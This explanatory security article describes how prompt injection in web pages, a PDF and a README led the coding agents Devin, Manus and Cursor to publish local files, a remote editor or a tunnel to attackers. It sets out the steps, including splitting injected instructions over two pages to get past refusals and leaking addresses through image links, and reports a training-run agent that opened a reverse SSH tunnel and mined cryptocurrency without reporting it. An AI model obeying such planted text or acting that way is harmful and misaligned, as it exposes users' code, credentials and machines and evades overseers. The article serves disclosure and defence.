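# Port-exposure exfiltration: how prompt injection makes coding agents publish local services to the internet

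## Coding agents and the tools that make a local port public

Port-exposure exfiltration is an attack that makes an AI coding agent use one of its own tools to publish what is on its machine. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. An agent that reads them during a task gives a service on its machine a public internet address and sends that address to the attacker, who opens it in a browser and finds files, or a whole remote workspace, that the owner never meant outsiders to reach.

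In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the attack on two commercial products, Cognition's Devin and Butterfly Effect's Manus. In both cases the tool that opened the port worked as designed, but an attacker could trigger it through prompt injection.

### Where a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI model that plans and carries out software tasks with tools such as a shell (a command line), a browser and a file editor. The model only produces text, some of which is requests to use a tool. The software around the model runs each request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

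*Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), a conference talk, divides coding agents by where they run. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and the Cursor editor run on the developer's own computer, while Devin, Google's Jules and the web version of OpenAI's Codex run in the cloud. The agent machine is the computer on which the agent runs its commands. For cloud agents, it is usually a virtual machine that the vendor supplies. Cognition calls Devin's the DevBox.

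Each Devin session runs on a rented virtual machine that starts from a fresh copy of a saved image, and nothing done in the session changes that image. Cognition compares the image to a developer's laptop, with the customer's code repositories, tools and credentials already on it. Passwords and keys that the customer has stored with Cognition are available in every session as environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read. Cognition notes that if the user logs in to a website through Devin's browser, the login lasts for the rest of the session.

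According to heise online's *39C3*, a press report on his talk, Rehberger still advises companies to prefer cloud agents because they are better isolated. The advice makes sense because a hijacked cloud agent at least does not run on an employee's own computer. A tool that gives the agent's machine a public address is a deliberate opening in that isolation.

Coding agents also do much of their work with nobody watching. According to Cognition's *Slack* guide, once a company has connected Devin to the chat service Slack, an employee can start a session by tagging @Devin in any channel. Devin then reads the thread and recent messages for context, works on its own machine and returns a pull request, a proposed code change for a colleague to review. By 2026, according to Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette*, Devin could also watch a channel and take up problems nobody had assigned to it, such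 as a passing complaint about errors from the billing service.

A user who keeps the session open can follow each command in a log and stop the work at any point. But people who delegate a job with a chat message mostly do so to avoid watching it. At the end they review the code, which may contain no trace of what else happened on the machine. Rehberger described Devin as "entirely unsupervised" after such a hand-off.

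### Ports, localhost and tunnels

A port is a numbered endpoint on a computer where a program accepts network connections. The numbers let one machine run many services at once. A program also listens on an address, which determines where those connections can come from. Replit, which runs a cloud coding platform, explains the two usual choices: a program listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections from every network the computer is attached to, while one listening on 127.0.0.1, also known as localhost, accepts them only from the same computer.

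Suppose a developer is building a page for an online shop with React, a common toolkit for web interfaces. React's development server uses port 3000 by default, so the developer can see the unfinished page by opening localhost:3000 in a browser. A colleague who opens the same address on another laptop sees nothing, because "localhost" refers to whichever machine the browser is running on. Using the developer's network address does not work either, because the server refuses connections from other machines. Most programming frameworks do this during development to keep unfinished work private.

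A tunnel is a relayed connection that lets outsiders reach a port on a machine that otherwise accepts no connections from the internet. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has one built in, and its *Port Forwarding* guide uses the same example of a small server on port 3000. The editor makes an outbound connection to a relay service in Microsoft's cloud, and the relay supplies a web address. When somebody opens that address, the relay passes the request through the existing connection to port 3000 and returns the answer. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic generally does not block this, because the editor opened the connection from the inside. The colleague can now browse the shop from anywhere, although the server still listens only on localhost.

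Developers often run local services without a password or with broad permissions because they assume nobody else can connect. Replit gives this as the reason localhost services are often less secure than those built for the public internet. A tunnel makes that assumption false, and the program behind the port cannot detect the change. The harm depends on what is listening on the port and who can use the public address. Visual Studio Code requires visitors to sign in with the owner's account unless the owner marks the port as public, which lets anyone with the link connect.

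### Why vendors build the tool in

Developers ordinarily expose local ports for harmless reasons. They may want to see how a page looks on a phone, and Microsoft recommends a tunnel for this, with a QR code to save typing the address. They may also want to let a client try a draft or receive automatic notifications from an outside service. Cloud agents work on a machine the user never sits at, so the user needs a link to open a web page the agent has built. Companies that rent out isolated machines for running code written by agents therefore offer port exposure as a standard feature. Deno's *Expose HTTP* documentation lists previews of AI-generated web apps among its uses, and Cloudflare has a function that returns a public address for a service inside its sandbox.

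Devin's version was a command named expose_port, which "exposes a local port to the internet and returns a public URL". Rehberger found it in Devin's system prompt, the instructions a vendor gives the model before any user's task, and reproduced the definition in *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post on his blog, Embrace the Red. The command's stated purpose is to let users test a frontend, the part of a web application that runs in the browser, and give feedback on it if they would rather not use Devin's built-in browser. The definition ends with a caution that the apps Devin exposes should not access any local backends, meaning the servers and databases behind the page.

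Someone at Cognition had evidently seen that a public page could lead outsiders further into the machine. The precaution was an instruction to the model, and Rehberger found no firewall restriction or user approval step to enforce it. (Cognition's documentation in late 2026 describes the link that Devin gives out for a running web app as private.) In Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, Rehberger reported that Manus had an equivalent command, deploy_expose_port, which also ran without anyone confirming it.

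### From planted text to a tool call

A safeguard written in prose is weak because a language model receives it in the same sequence of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, as everything else it reads. The developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this sequence combines the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened, and that the model cannot reliably distinguish which of them to follow. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted text.

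*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that a model will later read on someone else's behalf. Early discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. With indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the victim's system. The team tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and steered the chatbot's behaviour with text that was invisible to the user. They argued that when a model retrieves outside material, processing untrusted text is comparable to running untrusted code. The comparison is more literal for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because the agent has a shell and an instruction on a web page can become a command on a computer within seconds.

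In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by using queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. David C recommends thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead of comparing the attack to SQL injection.

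That idea is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy argued that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's request, and could not keep them apart.

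An AI agent is in a similar position to Hardy's compiler. It holds powers that its user and vendor gave it, but it also receives requests from whoever wrote the page it is reading. Hardy could fix his compiler by making it state whose authority it was using for each file it opened, but a model's request to open a port carries no reliable record of where the instruction came from. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and looks for safety in limiting what the surrounding system lets them do.

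The model cannot open a port by itself. The software around it has to carry out the request, and many products could ask a person first. When they do not, Rehberger calls the result automatic tool invocation. It is the last of three elements in a sequence he named the AI kill chain, in which a prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, and the deputy's tool calls run without human approval. In the port-exposure case, the injection arrives in a page or file that the agent opens for its task. The agent is allowed to publish ports, and it opens a tunnel for the attacker without asking anyone.

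Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, stresses the word "automatic" because products such as Claude Code rely on human confirmation as their defence. He adds that attackers have found ways around this defence, most notably by getting an agent to edit its own settings so that dangerous commands no longer need approval.

Rehberger's chain was inspired by Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data.

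Port exposure is a slightly awkward fit for the trifecta. Usually the agent sends the stolen data out, for example in the address of an image it loads from the attacker's server. With a tunnel, the attacker connects to the machine to fetch the data, and can keep looking around for as long as the tunnel stays open. But the attacker must first learn the tunnel's address, so Rehberger's attack still needed a conventional exfiltration channel, meaning any route by which data can leave the agent's machine for an attacker's server. That channel only had to carry a short message.

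### The Month of AI Bugs

Rehberger published both demonstrations on his blog, Embrace The Red, as part of his Month of AI Bugs project. In August 2025 he released roughly one report a day on security flaws in AI products, most of them coding agents. According to the project's home page, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he aimed to raise awareness of prompt injection and of the danger of relying on model output, and to draw attention to vendors that had not responded to private reports.

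The closing index, Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, lists 29 posts on ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf and others. Most describe a way to leak data or run an attacker's commands. Two concern port exposure, number 8 on Devin and number 25 on Manus. The Devin post was the last of three consecutive posts about that product. The two before it covered Devin's general susceptibility to injected commands and the other ways it could leak secrets.

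In December 2025 Rehberger presented the findings at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a large hacker conference, and showed the Devin demonstration again. His slides listed five ways Devin could leak secrets. One was expose_port, and the other four, which almost any cloud coding agent has, were the shell, the browser, image links and connections to other services. A conference paper with the same title as the talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), followed in February and described the AI kill chain as a pattern that recurs across vendors.

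## Publishing the file system: the attack on Devin

Rehberger tested Devin in April 2025 on a plan that cost $500 for 30 days. His attack required no access to the victim's Cognition account. The attacker had to run a website with two prepared pages, log the requests it received, and get Devin to visit while it was working for the victim.

### From a web page to an open folder

The attack starts when a user asks Devin to look at some websites or investigate a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or request posted on a software project's page. Almost anyone can post an issue on a public project, so an attacker can leave a link in one. Rehberger found that agents readily follow such links. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, published two days before the port-exposure post, Devin read an issue that mentioned a support tool and went to the attacker's site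 to get it.

When Devin opens the attacker's first page, the page's text enters the model's input alongside the user's task. Rehberger disguised his page as a request for debugging help, with instructions to start a small Python web server offering a folder's contents on port 8000, leave it running, and visit another page for further instructions. Devin did all of this. Embrace the Red describes the result as exposing the file system, while the slides of *Agentic ProbLLMs* specify the home folder, the part of the disk that belongs to the account Devin works under. Devin puts its copies of the customer's code repositories there by default, according to a copy of its system prompt in the online archive elifuzz. Nobody outside the machine could reach the server yet.

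The second page contained instructions for Devin to call expose_port on port 8000. The tool opened the tunnel and returned a public address ending in .devinapps.com. The attacker did not yet have this address, so the page also contained instructions for Devin to display an image from the attacker's site in its chat with the user. The image's web address was to include the new .devinapps.com link.

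This works because many chat programs format a model's replies with Markdown, a notation in which an image is written as a web address, and request the image from that address as soon as they display the reply. An address can carry extra text at the end, and the server that receives the request can record all of it, even if the image doesn't exist. If a model writes stolen text into an image address, displaying the reply therefore sends the text to that server without the user clicking anything. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, published the day before, calls this one of the most common security flaws in AI applications.

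The attacker finds the link in the site's log and opens it in a browser. In the demonstration, the files appeared.

Cognition had already had a security flaw involving secret addresses on the same domain. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-56083 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, before 12 December 2024 anyone who discovered the address of a "Use Devin's Machine" session could change the code in it. A customer could reveal the address by posting a screenshot. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56083* (2024), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of the flaw, rates its severity 8.1 out of 10. Cognition fixed it by requiring authentication as well as the address, according to *Devin Agent Security Risks* by the security company Adversa AI. Four months later, Rehberger used expose_port to create another address on the domain, which let anyone who knew it read files but not change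 them.

### Why two pages worked better than one

Rehberger's first attempts failed. Devin often refused when a single page asked for the whole sequence. He then tried a technique he had learned from attacking other browsing agents, which was to steer the agent gradually through several pages or domains. When he split the requests between two pages, Devin carried them out without objection, and the slides of *Agentic ProbLLMs* describe this version as working consistently.

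Each page contained requests a developer might plausibly make. Programmers often start a local file server to check a page or move some files, and Cognition built expose_port to publish local ports. The harm came from serving private files at a public address that a stranger knew. A check that looks at one action at a time can easily miss this combination. Whether it is safe to publish port 8000 depends on what is already listening there and who asked, and the command contains neither fact.

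When Devin read the second page, it probably still had a record of the file server it had just started, because agents normally keep their earlier steps in the model's input. If so, the model failed to connect the new request with the earlier one. This is an inference, because Rehberger did not test other explanations. The second page may have been worded more mildly, or an agent that has followed a site's instructions once may be more likely to keep following them.

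Rehberger got around other refusals with equally small changes. When Devin refused to look up a secret by its exact name, searching for a pattern that matched the name worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes refused to send data to domains that security testers are known to use, but never refused when he used a domain of his own. The data would have gone to the same person in both cases. The refusals depended on how suspicious a request looked, which the attacker controls.

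Sending Devin to another site also made the attacks more reliable. In the malware demonstration, the attack worked much more often when the GitHub issue only gave Devin a reason to visit a page Rehberger controlled, which contained the remaining instructions, though he also saw Devin follow fairly complex instructions directly from GitHub. Such an issue contains little for a human moderator or an automated filter to notice.

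### Limits that existed only as instructions

The definition of expose_port includes a caution about local backends, but read literally, that caution does not cover this attack, because a plain file server only serves files and needs no backend.

The command also gave Devin no way to limit access with a password, an expiry time or a list of permitted visitors. *Devin AI System Prompt* (liam-ellis, 2025), published on 30 May, between Rehberger's tests and his posts, contains a copy of Devin's tool list. It has the same definition of expose_port, and the only setting is the port number.

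The prompt also contained broader rules. When Cognition launched Devin 2.0 in April 2025, the Chinese technology blogger Aitrainee reprinted a leaked copy of the general instructions in *当初吹上天的 Devin,现 $20/月对标 Cursor*. Devin was to treat code and customer data as sensitive, never share sensitive data with third parties, and get the user's explicit permission before communicating externally. If Rehberger's Devin had the same rules, which is likely given the date, the attack made it break all of them. Rehberger calls this style of security "Pretty Please, Don't Leak My Keys" in his slide on the system prompt.

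A later copy of the prompt in elifuzz, time-stamped 8 September 2025, a month after Rehberger's post, says Devin can "ask for permission to deploy the app or expose a local port". The line appears in a rule against sending users localhost links, which would not work for them, and offers asking as an alternative. An older copy in the same archive lacks the line, as does the one that Aitrainee reprinted, so Devin probably had no such instruction during the tests. The September prompt also describes a button for approving deployments, but requires it only for two other commands, which publish finished applications. The definition of expose_port had not changed. For that command, asking permission still depended on the model following the prompt, and an injected page could instruct it not to ask.

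Rehberger points out that Devin, or any other agent, could also take a harmful action without an attacker, because of a backdoor or another hidden tendency in the model. He did not demonstrate this, but he observed no control outside the model that would have stopped it from opening a port, whatever the cause.

### What an open port adds

By the time the port-exposure post appeared, Rehberger had shown that Devin could leak secrets in simpler ways. Devin's machine had unrestricted internet access by default. In one test, a GitHub issue led Devin to send its environment variables, including the customer's stored secrets, to an outside server from the command line. Its first few commands failed, and it corrected them until one worked. In another test, Devin wrote a short Python script to encode the secrets, then opened a web address containing them in its browser. It also pasted access tokens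 for Slack and the project tracker Jira into a form on an outside website. The image method also worked for environment variables.

Many chat services fetch a preview of any link that someone posts, and that request would leak a secret placed in the link. When Devin posted such a link to Slack, Slack sent no preview request, apparently because Cognition had switched previews off for Devin's messages. The secret could still leak if a person clicked the link, which looked harmless because Devin had hidden the secret in invisible characters.

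In the malware demonstration, Devin followed the issue to the supposed support tool, downloaded the program and tried to run it. When the operating system denied permission, Devin opened another terminal, gave the file permission to run and tried again. The program then connected to Rehberger's server and gave him a remote shell, which let him run commands on Devin's machine.

An attacker who had all these options in April 2025 did not need expose_port. A remote shell can do everything a file server can, and can also change files and run programs. An agent with a shell and unrestricted internet access could, in principle, even replace the tunnel by installing tunnelling software from elsewhere. Rehberger did not compare the routes, so what port exposure adds can only be inferred from how each one works.

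The clearest difference is how much the attacker has to know beforehand. To steal data with an image or a browser address, the attacker has to specify in the injected text what to take, and the result has to fit in a web address. That suits passwords and keys, which are short and stored in predictable places, but not a company's source code, where the attacker knows neither the file names nor which files matter. With a file server, the attacker can look through the folders before choosing what to take. The file server has less of an advantage over the shell, because a hijacked agent could also use the shell to pack the entire home folder into one file and upload it.

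The file server would not expose the customer's stored secrets unless a project file contained a copy, because they are held in environment variables, not in files in the home folder. An attacker who wanted both the code and the secrets would do better to combine the file server with a method that reads environment variables.

An attacker can also visit an open port repeatedly and see Devin's latest changes while it works, whereas an upload captures the files at one moment. Willison, summarising the attack, wrote that an attacker could exploit the server "at their leisure". However, according to the September copy of the prompt, Devin's machine keeps running after the user closes the web page but shuts down once Devin reports that the task is complete. Access would then last only for a working session. Rehberger did not report how long his link stayed active.

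The remaining difference is the path the data takes. A direct upload connects the agent's machine to the attacker's server, and a firewall could block that connection or a monitoring system could flag it as unfamiliar. With expose_port, the files leave through Cognition's .devinapps.com domain. A company that restricted Devin's machine to approved sites might well allow that domain, because the product uses it. The machines Rehberger tested had no outgoing restrictions, so the attack didn't need this advantage there.

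Unlike Rehberger's malware attack, the port-exposure attack brings no hostile program onto the machine. It uses Python and the vendor's own tool, so antivirus software would have little to detect. That made no difference on Devin's machines, which Rehberger told Cognition had no such protection, and his malware ran. In early attempts, however, Devin quickly cancelled the malware, so he had to prepare commands that would run the moment it connected. A web server running in the background is normal in software development, and Devin left the one in the port-exposure attack running, as the page had asked.

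Port exposure therefore gave an attacker little extra power over Devin in April 2025. It would matter more on a machine where the vendor had blocked uploads to unknown servers and scanned for malware but left the tunnel available.

### The evidence and the disclosure

All the evidence for the attack comes from Rehberger. His post documents a complete run with screenshots, which shows that the attack was possible. He did not report how many times he tried it or how often it succeeded, so "often" and "consistently" are his impressions and cannot be used to estimate how frequently a real attack would have worked. Cognition has also changed Devin since April 2025.

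The copies of the system prompt that others published support his account of the tool, but they do not test the attack. Adversa AI's risk profile does not test it either. It bases its port-exposure finding on his post and overstates his results in two places. It says Devin followed malicious instructions "without resistance", although he reported refusals, and it lists link previews among the channels that leaked secrets, although they were the only one that did not leak automatically.

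Rehberger reported the flaws to Cognition on 6 April 2025, and the company acknowledged the report a few days later. He then asked several times when it would fix them but received no answer. On 8 August, 124 days after the report, he published the port-exposure attack on Embrace the Red to warn users so they could decide what to let Devin access.

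## Publishing a remote-control service: Manus and Cursor

In the attack on Devin, the agent had to start a file server before it published anything. Manus's machine already came with VS Code Server, a version of Microsoft's editor that runs on one computer and lets someone use it from a browser on another. This is more useful to an attacker than a file server because it includes a terminal, so anyone who logs in can run commands on the machine as well as read and change its files.

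### From a PDF to a login

Manus is a general-purpose agent that writes programs and summarises documents. Embrace the Red describes an attack on it that begins with a PDF, whose last lines contained instructions for Manus to follow while summarising it. Manus was to publish a certain port with deploy_expose_port, look up a piece of information on the machine, and open a page on the attacker's site with both results in the URL. If everything worked, it was also to write a short poem about software bugs in the style of a caveman.

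Manus called the tool, which returned a public address for the editor. Manus then read the editor's password from a configuration file on the same machine and opened the attacker's page in its browser. The attacker's server logged the request, including the editor's address and password. Rehberger opened the address, logged in with the password and gained what he called "full control of the host".

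Manus did not ask for confirmation before opening the port or visiting the unfamiliar site, and the tool that opened the port did not restrict which network addresses could connect to it. Manus also displayed images from untrusted sites, the weakness that had leaked the link from Devin. This gave an attacker a second way to get data out, so blocking only one would not have been enough. In a separate test, Rehberger used an image to extract the first message a user had typed.

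The PDF's instructions were much blunter than those on the two disguised pages that had worked on Devin. All the requests were in one passage, which named the tool. The published text, which is partly redacted, includes no reason why a summary would require an open port. Rehberger mentions no refusals by Manus, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made, so we can't tell from the two posts which agent was easier to attack.

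### Why the password gave no protection

Manus's editor required a password, so unlike Devin's file server, it would have blocked a stranger who had found only its public address. But the password was in a file on the agent's own machine, and the agent routinely reads files there, so anyone who could direct the agent could also get the password. The attacker had to steal both the address and the password instead of just the address, but both were short enough to fit in a single URL.

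Hiding the file better would probably not have helped. Manus explains in a January 2026 post that the agent can gain root access to its sandbox, the virtual machine on which it works. Root access gives the agent an administrator's control over the whole machine, so file permissions would not stop it. If the machine had stored the password only in scrambled form, as websites do, the agent could not have read it but could have set a new one. The post appeared seven months after Rehberger reported the attack, so the machine he tested may have differed in detail.

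The password check worked as designed, but it treated any visitor who knew the password as the machine's owner, and the agent could give the password to anyone.

### Reading files and controlling a machine

Devin's file server only let an attacker read files, but a terminal also lets an attacker change them and run programs. An intruder on Manus's machine could read environment variables, install software, and use the machine's processor and internet connection for other purposes. The intruder could also alter the agent's work before the user received it, for example by adding a few lines of code to a website to send each visitor's password elsewhere. Rehberger's post documents the login but not these further steps, which require only an ordinary terminal.

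An attacker's changes to a Manus sandbox could also still be there when the user resumes work days later. According to Manus, a sandbox sleeps when idle and wakes with its files unchanged when the user returns to the task. The company may delete it after 7 days of continuous sleep on a free account, or 21 days on a paid one.

Manus limits the damage by running each task in its own virtual machine, or sandbox. The company says that nothing done inside a sandbox affects other tasks or the Manus service, or can reach the user's account data. If that isolation holds, an attacker who hijacks one task gets only that task's machine. But the machine contains the files the user uploaded, everything the agent has made, and sometimes tokens, which are keys that let software use an outside service in the user's name. Isolation does not contain the loss of a token, because a stolen token can work from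 any computer until somebody cancels it.

Manus warns users to check for private data before they invite a collaborator, because a collaborator can read and change files in the sandbox through the agent. Once collaboration begins, it also switches off the task's connectors, which link to the user's other services. An attacker who logs in to the editor has more direct access than a collaborator, but triggers neither safeguard because the user hasn't invited anyone.

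Manus has since expanded what its agent can access. Manus's help page *What is the Cloud Computer* describes a cloud machine that stays on indefinitely, for jobs such as running a chat bot around the clock, and a desktop mode that connects the agent to the user's own computer. Rehberger's 2025 demonstration covered neither. A similar attack on the cloud machine could give an intruder a computer that is always on, and one on the desktop mode could reach the user's personal files.

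Rehberger reported the flaws on 1 June 2025 through Manus's ordinary support email, the only channel he could find. The company replied, and they corresponded for some time. He sent it a draft of his post about a month before publication, but when the post appeared in August, he still had no clear commitment to specific fixes. In December, *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup* (Smith, 2025) reported that Meta had agreed to buy Manus. The deal fell through and Manus was independent again by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

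### Cursor's tunnel and the stolen sign-in

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has a remote tunnel that lets developers reach their own computer from another place. Users sign in through GitHub, which is an improvement on Manus, where the weakness was a password in a local file. *NomShub* (Vikkii and Rousseau, 2026) showed that an injected instruction could defeat this protection too. Vikkii and Rousseau work for Straiker, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the danger it describes.

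Their attack starts with a repository, a shared folder of code. They took a genuine template for FastAPI, a Python toolkit for building web services, and added a false setup guide to its README, the file that explains how to use a project. The guide presented the tunnel as a normal part of the installation. When a user asked Cursor's agent to set up the template, the agent read the README and followed the guide.

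The agent closed any running tunnel, deleted the saved GitHub login and started a new tunnel. With no saved login, the tunnel program had to ask for a fresh sign-in, which it did with a device code, a method designed for equipment without a browser. Many television apps work the same way. The screen shows a short code, and the viewer types it into a website on a phone. The website then connects the television to the viewer's account, but the television cannot check who typed the code.

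In the attack, the agent sent the code to the attacker's server, and the attacker entered it on GitHub while signed in to their own account. GitHub then authorised that account to use the tunnel. On Cursor, the attacker therefore registered as the owner instead of copying the owner's key, as the attacker did on Manus. The agent also sent the tunnel's identifying details, so the attacker knew where to connect. A strong password or a second login step on the victim's GitHub account would not have helped, because the attack did not involve the victim's password.

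Vikkii and Rousseau worked out the tunnel's undocumented protocol and found that the program on the victim's computer accepted anyone the relay let through, with no further check. Once connected, an attacker could run programs and read, write and delete files without a prompt.

Cursor's agent started the tunnel from the shell as a separate program on the disk, whereas Manus had a named tool for opening ports, deploy_expose_port, which the vendor had described to the model. A vendor that checked only the agent's list of tools would therefore have missed Cursor's tunnel. The working program came with every Cursor installation, even though a Cursor engineer had told users on the company's forum in December 2025 that Cursor did not support remote tunnels natively.

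### On the developer's own computer

An attacker can do much more damage through Cursor than through Manus, because Cursor usually runs on a developer's laptop, while Manus's agent works on a rented machine set aside for one task. An attacker who takes over the laptop through the tunnel can do whatever the logged-in user can do, including reading private keys for other servers, cloud credentials and files from every other project. The agent needed none of these to set up a web template.

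The attacker can keep reconnecting without another injection for as long as the tunnel program runs and nobody revokes the GitHub authorisation or deletes the tunnel's registration. A weakness in the sandbox meant to confine the agent's commands also let the attack install a script that would restart itself.

In Straiker's example of the attack, the user opens the repository and also asks the agent to set up the project. Vikkii and Rousseau nevertheless write that merely opening the repository triggers the attack, and SecurityWeek's *Cursor AI Vulnerability Exposed Developer Devices* repeats this. The setup request is small and natural, but someone who opened the folder only to read the code would not have made it. Vikkii and Rousseau also report that the victim sees no warning, yet they advise users to look out for tunnel commands before approving an agent's actions. How much the victim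 sees may therefore depend on how freely they let the agent run commands.

Vikkii and Rousseau found the flaws on 16 January 2026 and reported them to Cursor on 2 February. By their timeline, Cursor acknowledged the report on 1 April and released version 3.0 with a fix on 2 April, and they published on 3 April. Users had about a day to update before the details were public.

The fix appears to address the sandbox weakness, which Cursor rated as high severity and paid a reward for. Straiker rated the whole attack chain as critical. Neither Straiker nor SecurityWeek reports that version 3.0 removed the tunnel or required the user's confirmation before it starts. Straiker's article, published the day after the release, still recommends that Cursor add this confirmation. An agent that could no longer escape its sandbox might still have been able to start the tunnel.

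### Real attacks through the same kind of tunnel

Spies had already used this kind of tunnel without any AI. In September 2024, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an espionage campaign against government bodies in Southeast Asia and attributed it to Stately Taurus, a Chinese group also known as Mustang Panda. The group used the tunnel in Visual Studio Code, which relies on the same Microsoft relay service as Cursor's tunnel.

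An intruder who can run a command on a victim's computer can start the editor's tunnel there, bringing a portable copy of the editor if needed. The program returns a link, and once the intruder signs in to GitHub with their own account, a browser version of the editor opens, connected to the victim's machine. Stately Taurus used this access to explore networks, install malware and take sensitive data, and set up a scheduled task to keep the connection available. The security researcher Truvis Thornton had described the method publicly in September 2023, and Unit 42 believed Stately Taurus was the first to use it in a real attack.

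*Darktrace Identifies Campaign Targeting South Korea Leveraging VS Code for Remote Access* (Gould, 2026) describes a later campaign, aligned with North Korea, that used scripts and decoy documents to install a Visual Studio Code tunnel on its targets' computers. One decoy appeared to be about selecting students for a master's programme.

Vikkii and Rousseau argue that their attack automates what such groups do by hand. This is true of the sign-in, since Stately Taurus also connected the tunnel to its own GitHub account. The Cursor attack is new in that the agent ran the command after reading a README, whereas Stately Taurus first needed some other way to run a command on the computer.

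The real campaign also casts some doubt on how invisible these tunnels are. Straiker calls detection on the network nearly impossible because the traffic goes to Microsoft's cloud over ordinary encrypted web connections and resembles normal developer activity. It also says security software trusts the tunnel program because it has a valid signature. Yet Unit 42 found the Stately Taurus activity by searching its monitoring data for a password that the group had used to lock stolen archives in an earlier campaign. The data also recorded programs that the intruders ran through the editor. The tunnel is itself a running program, which should stand out on the computer of someone who never works remotely. Straiker advises users to watch for unexpected tunnel processes.

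The attacks on Manus and Cursor were research demonstrations, and there appears to be no publicly known case of a criminal or spy making a coding agent open a tunnel this way. Researchers have continued to find other routes to the same result. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code users to a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that gives an attacker a command line on it.

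The closest real event involved no attacker. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an AI agent called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder until they compared the alert times with the model's logs and found that the agent was producing the traffic. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that allows remote access from outside, from an Alibaba machine to an external address. It had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

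None of the agent's tasks had called for a tunnel or mining. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Rehberger had warned that an agent might open a port without any prompt injection, and here an agent had opened a tunnel on a company's real servers. The agent did not report it, and the team learned of it from a firewall outside the agent's control.

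## Defences and what vendors have done

Rehberger's April 2025 advice to Cognition, listed on Embrace The Red, begins with a warning not to depend on model behaviour, prompting or confirmations in the chat to keep tool use safe. His later recommendations to Manus also mostly cover the software around the model, including which sites the agent can contact and who can reach a port it has opened.

In the attack on Devin, the agent opened a page the attacker had prepared, started a file server, opened a second page, published the server with expose_port and leaked the address through an image in the chat. The attacker then visited the address. The table shows how each control would affect that sequence if it were the only one in place and worked as intended.

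| Control | Where the attack on Devin stops |
|---|---|
| Model that recognises the injection | At the first or second page, before the port opens |
| Approval outside the chat | At expose_port, if the user declines |
| Login on the public address | At the attacker's visit, because the attacker cannot sign in |
| IP allowlist on the public address | At the attacker's visit, unless it comes from an approved network |
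| Allowlist for the machine's outgoing connections | At the first page, because the attacker's site is not on the list |
| Blocking images from outside sites | After the port opens, because the attacker never receives the address |
| Keeping secrets off the machine | Nowhere; the attacker still gets the source code |
| Logs and alerts | Nowhere, though somebody may end the session sooner |

These results hold only for an attacker who repeats Rehberger's steps exactly. A real attacker can change the steps, and some of the controls are much easier to get around than others.

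### Models that resist injection

A model that ignored every planted instruction would stop the attack at the first page without interrupting the user. It would also prevent leaks that involve no port. But an attacker can keep trying. If a model follows one planted instruction in 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who plants 100 instructions has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better. Rehberger needed only a few changes of wording and a second page to get past Devin's refusals.

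More caution also makes an agent less useful, because each step of the attack is ordinary work. An example in Cloudflare's sandbox documentation starts a Python file server on port 8000 and then exposes it, the same steps that Rehberger used his pages to request from Devin. A model that refused to combine these steps would refuse developers who were following the documentation.

Rehberger also proposed a separate "prompt injection monitor" that would start checking when Devin browses to an untrusted site or downloads a program. Such a monitor could factor in where a request came from. But if the monitor is a language model, the attacker can write text to mislead it too.

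### Approval outside the chat

Out-of-band approval is a confirmation that the user gives through a separate interface and that the model cannot supply or imitate. The software does not open a port until the user presses a button, so text on a web page cannot trigger the approval. Asking in the chat is a weaker defence because the model decides whether to ask and whether the reply counts as approval. Devin's September 2025 prompt left both decisions to the model.

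The user also needs enough information to decide. A request to open port 8000 looks routine to anyone developing a website, so the user would have to see what the agent is about to publish. For Devin, that is every file in its home folder, and for Manus, it is a remote editor with a terminal.

Even a well-designed approval step covers only the actions that trigger it. A check on port-opening tools would have missed the tunnel that Cursor's agent started from the shell, and would not stop an agent from uploading the files directly.

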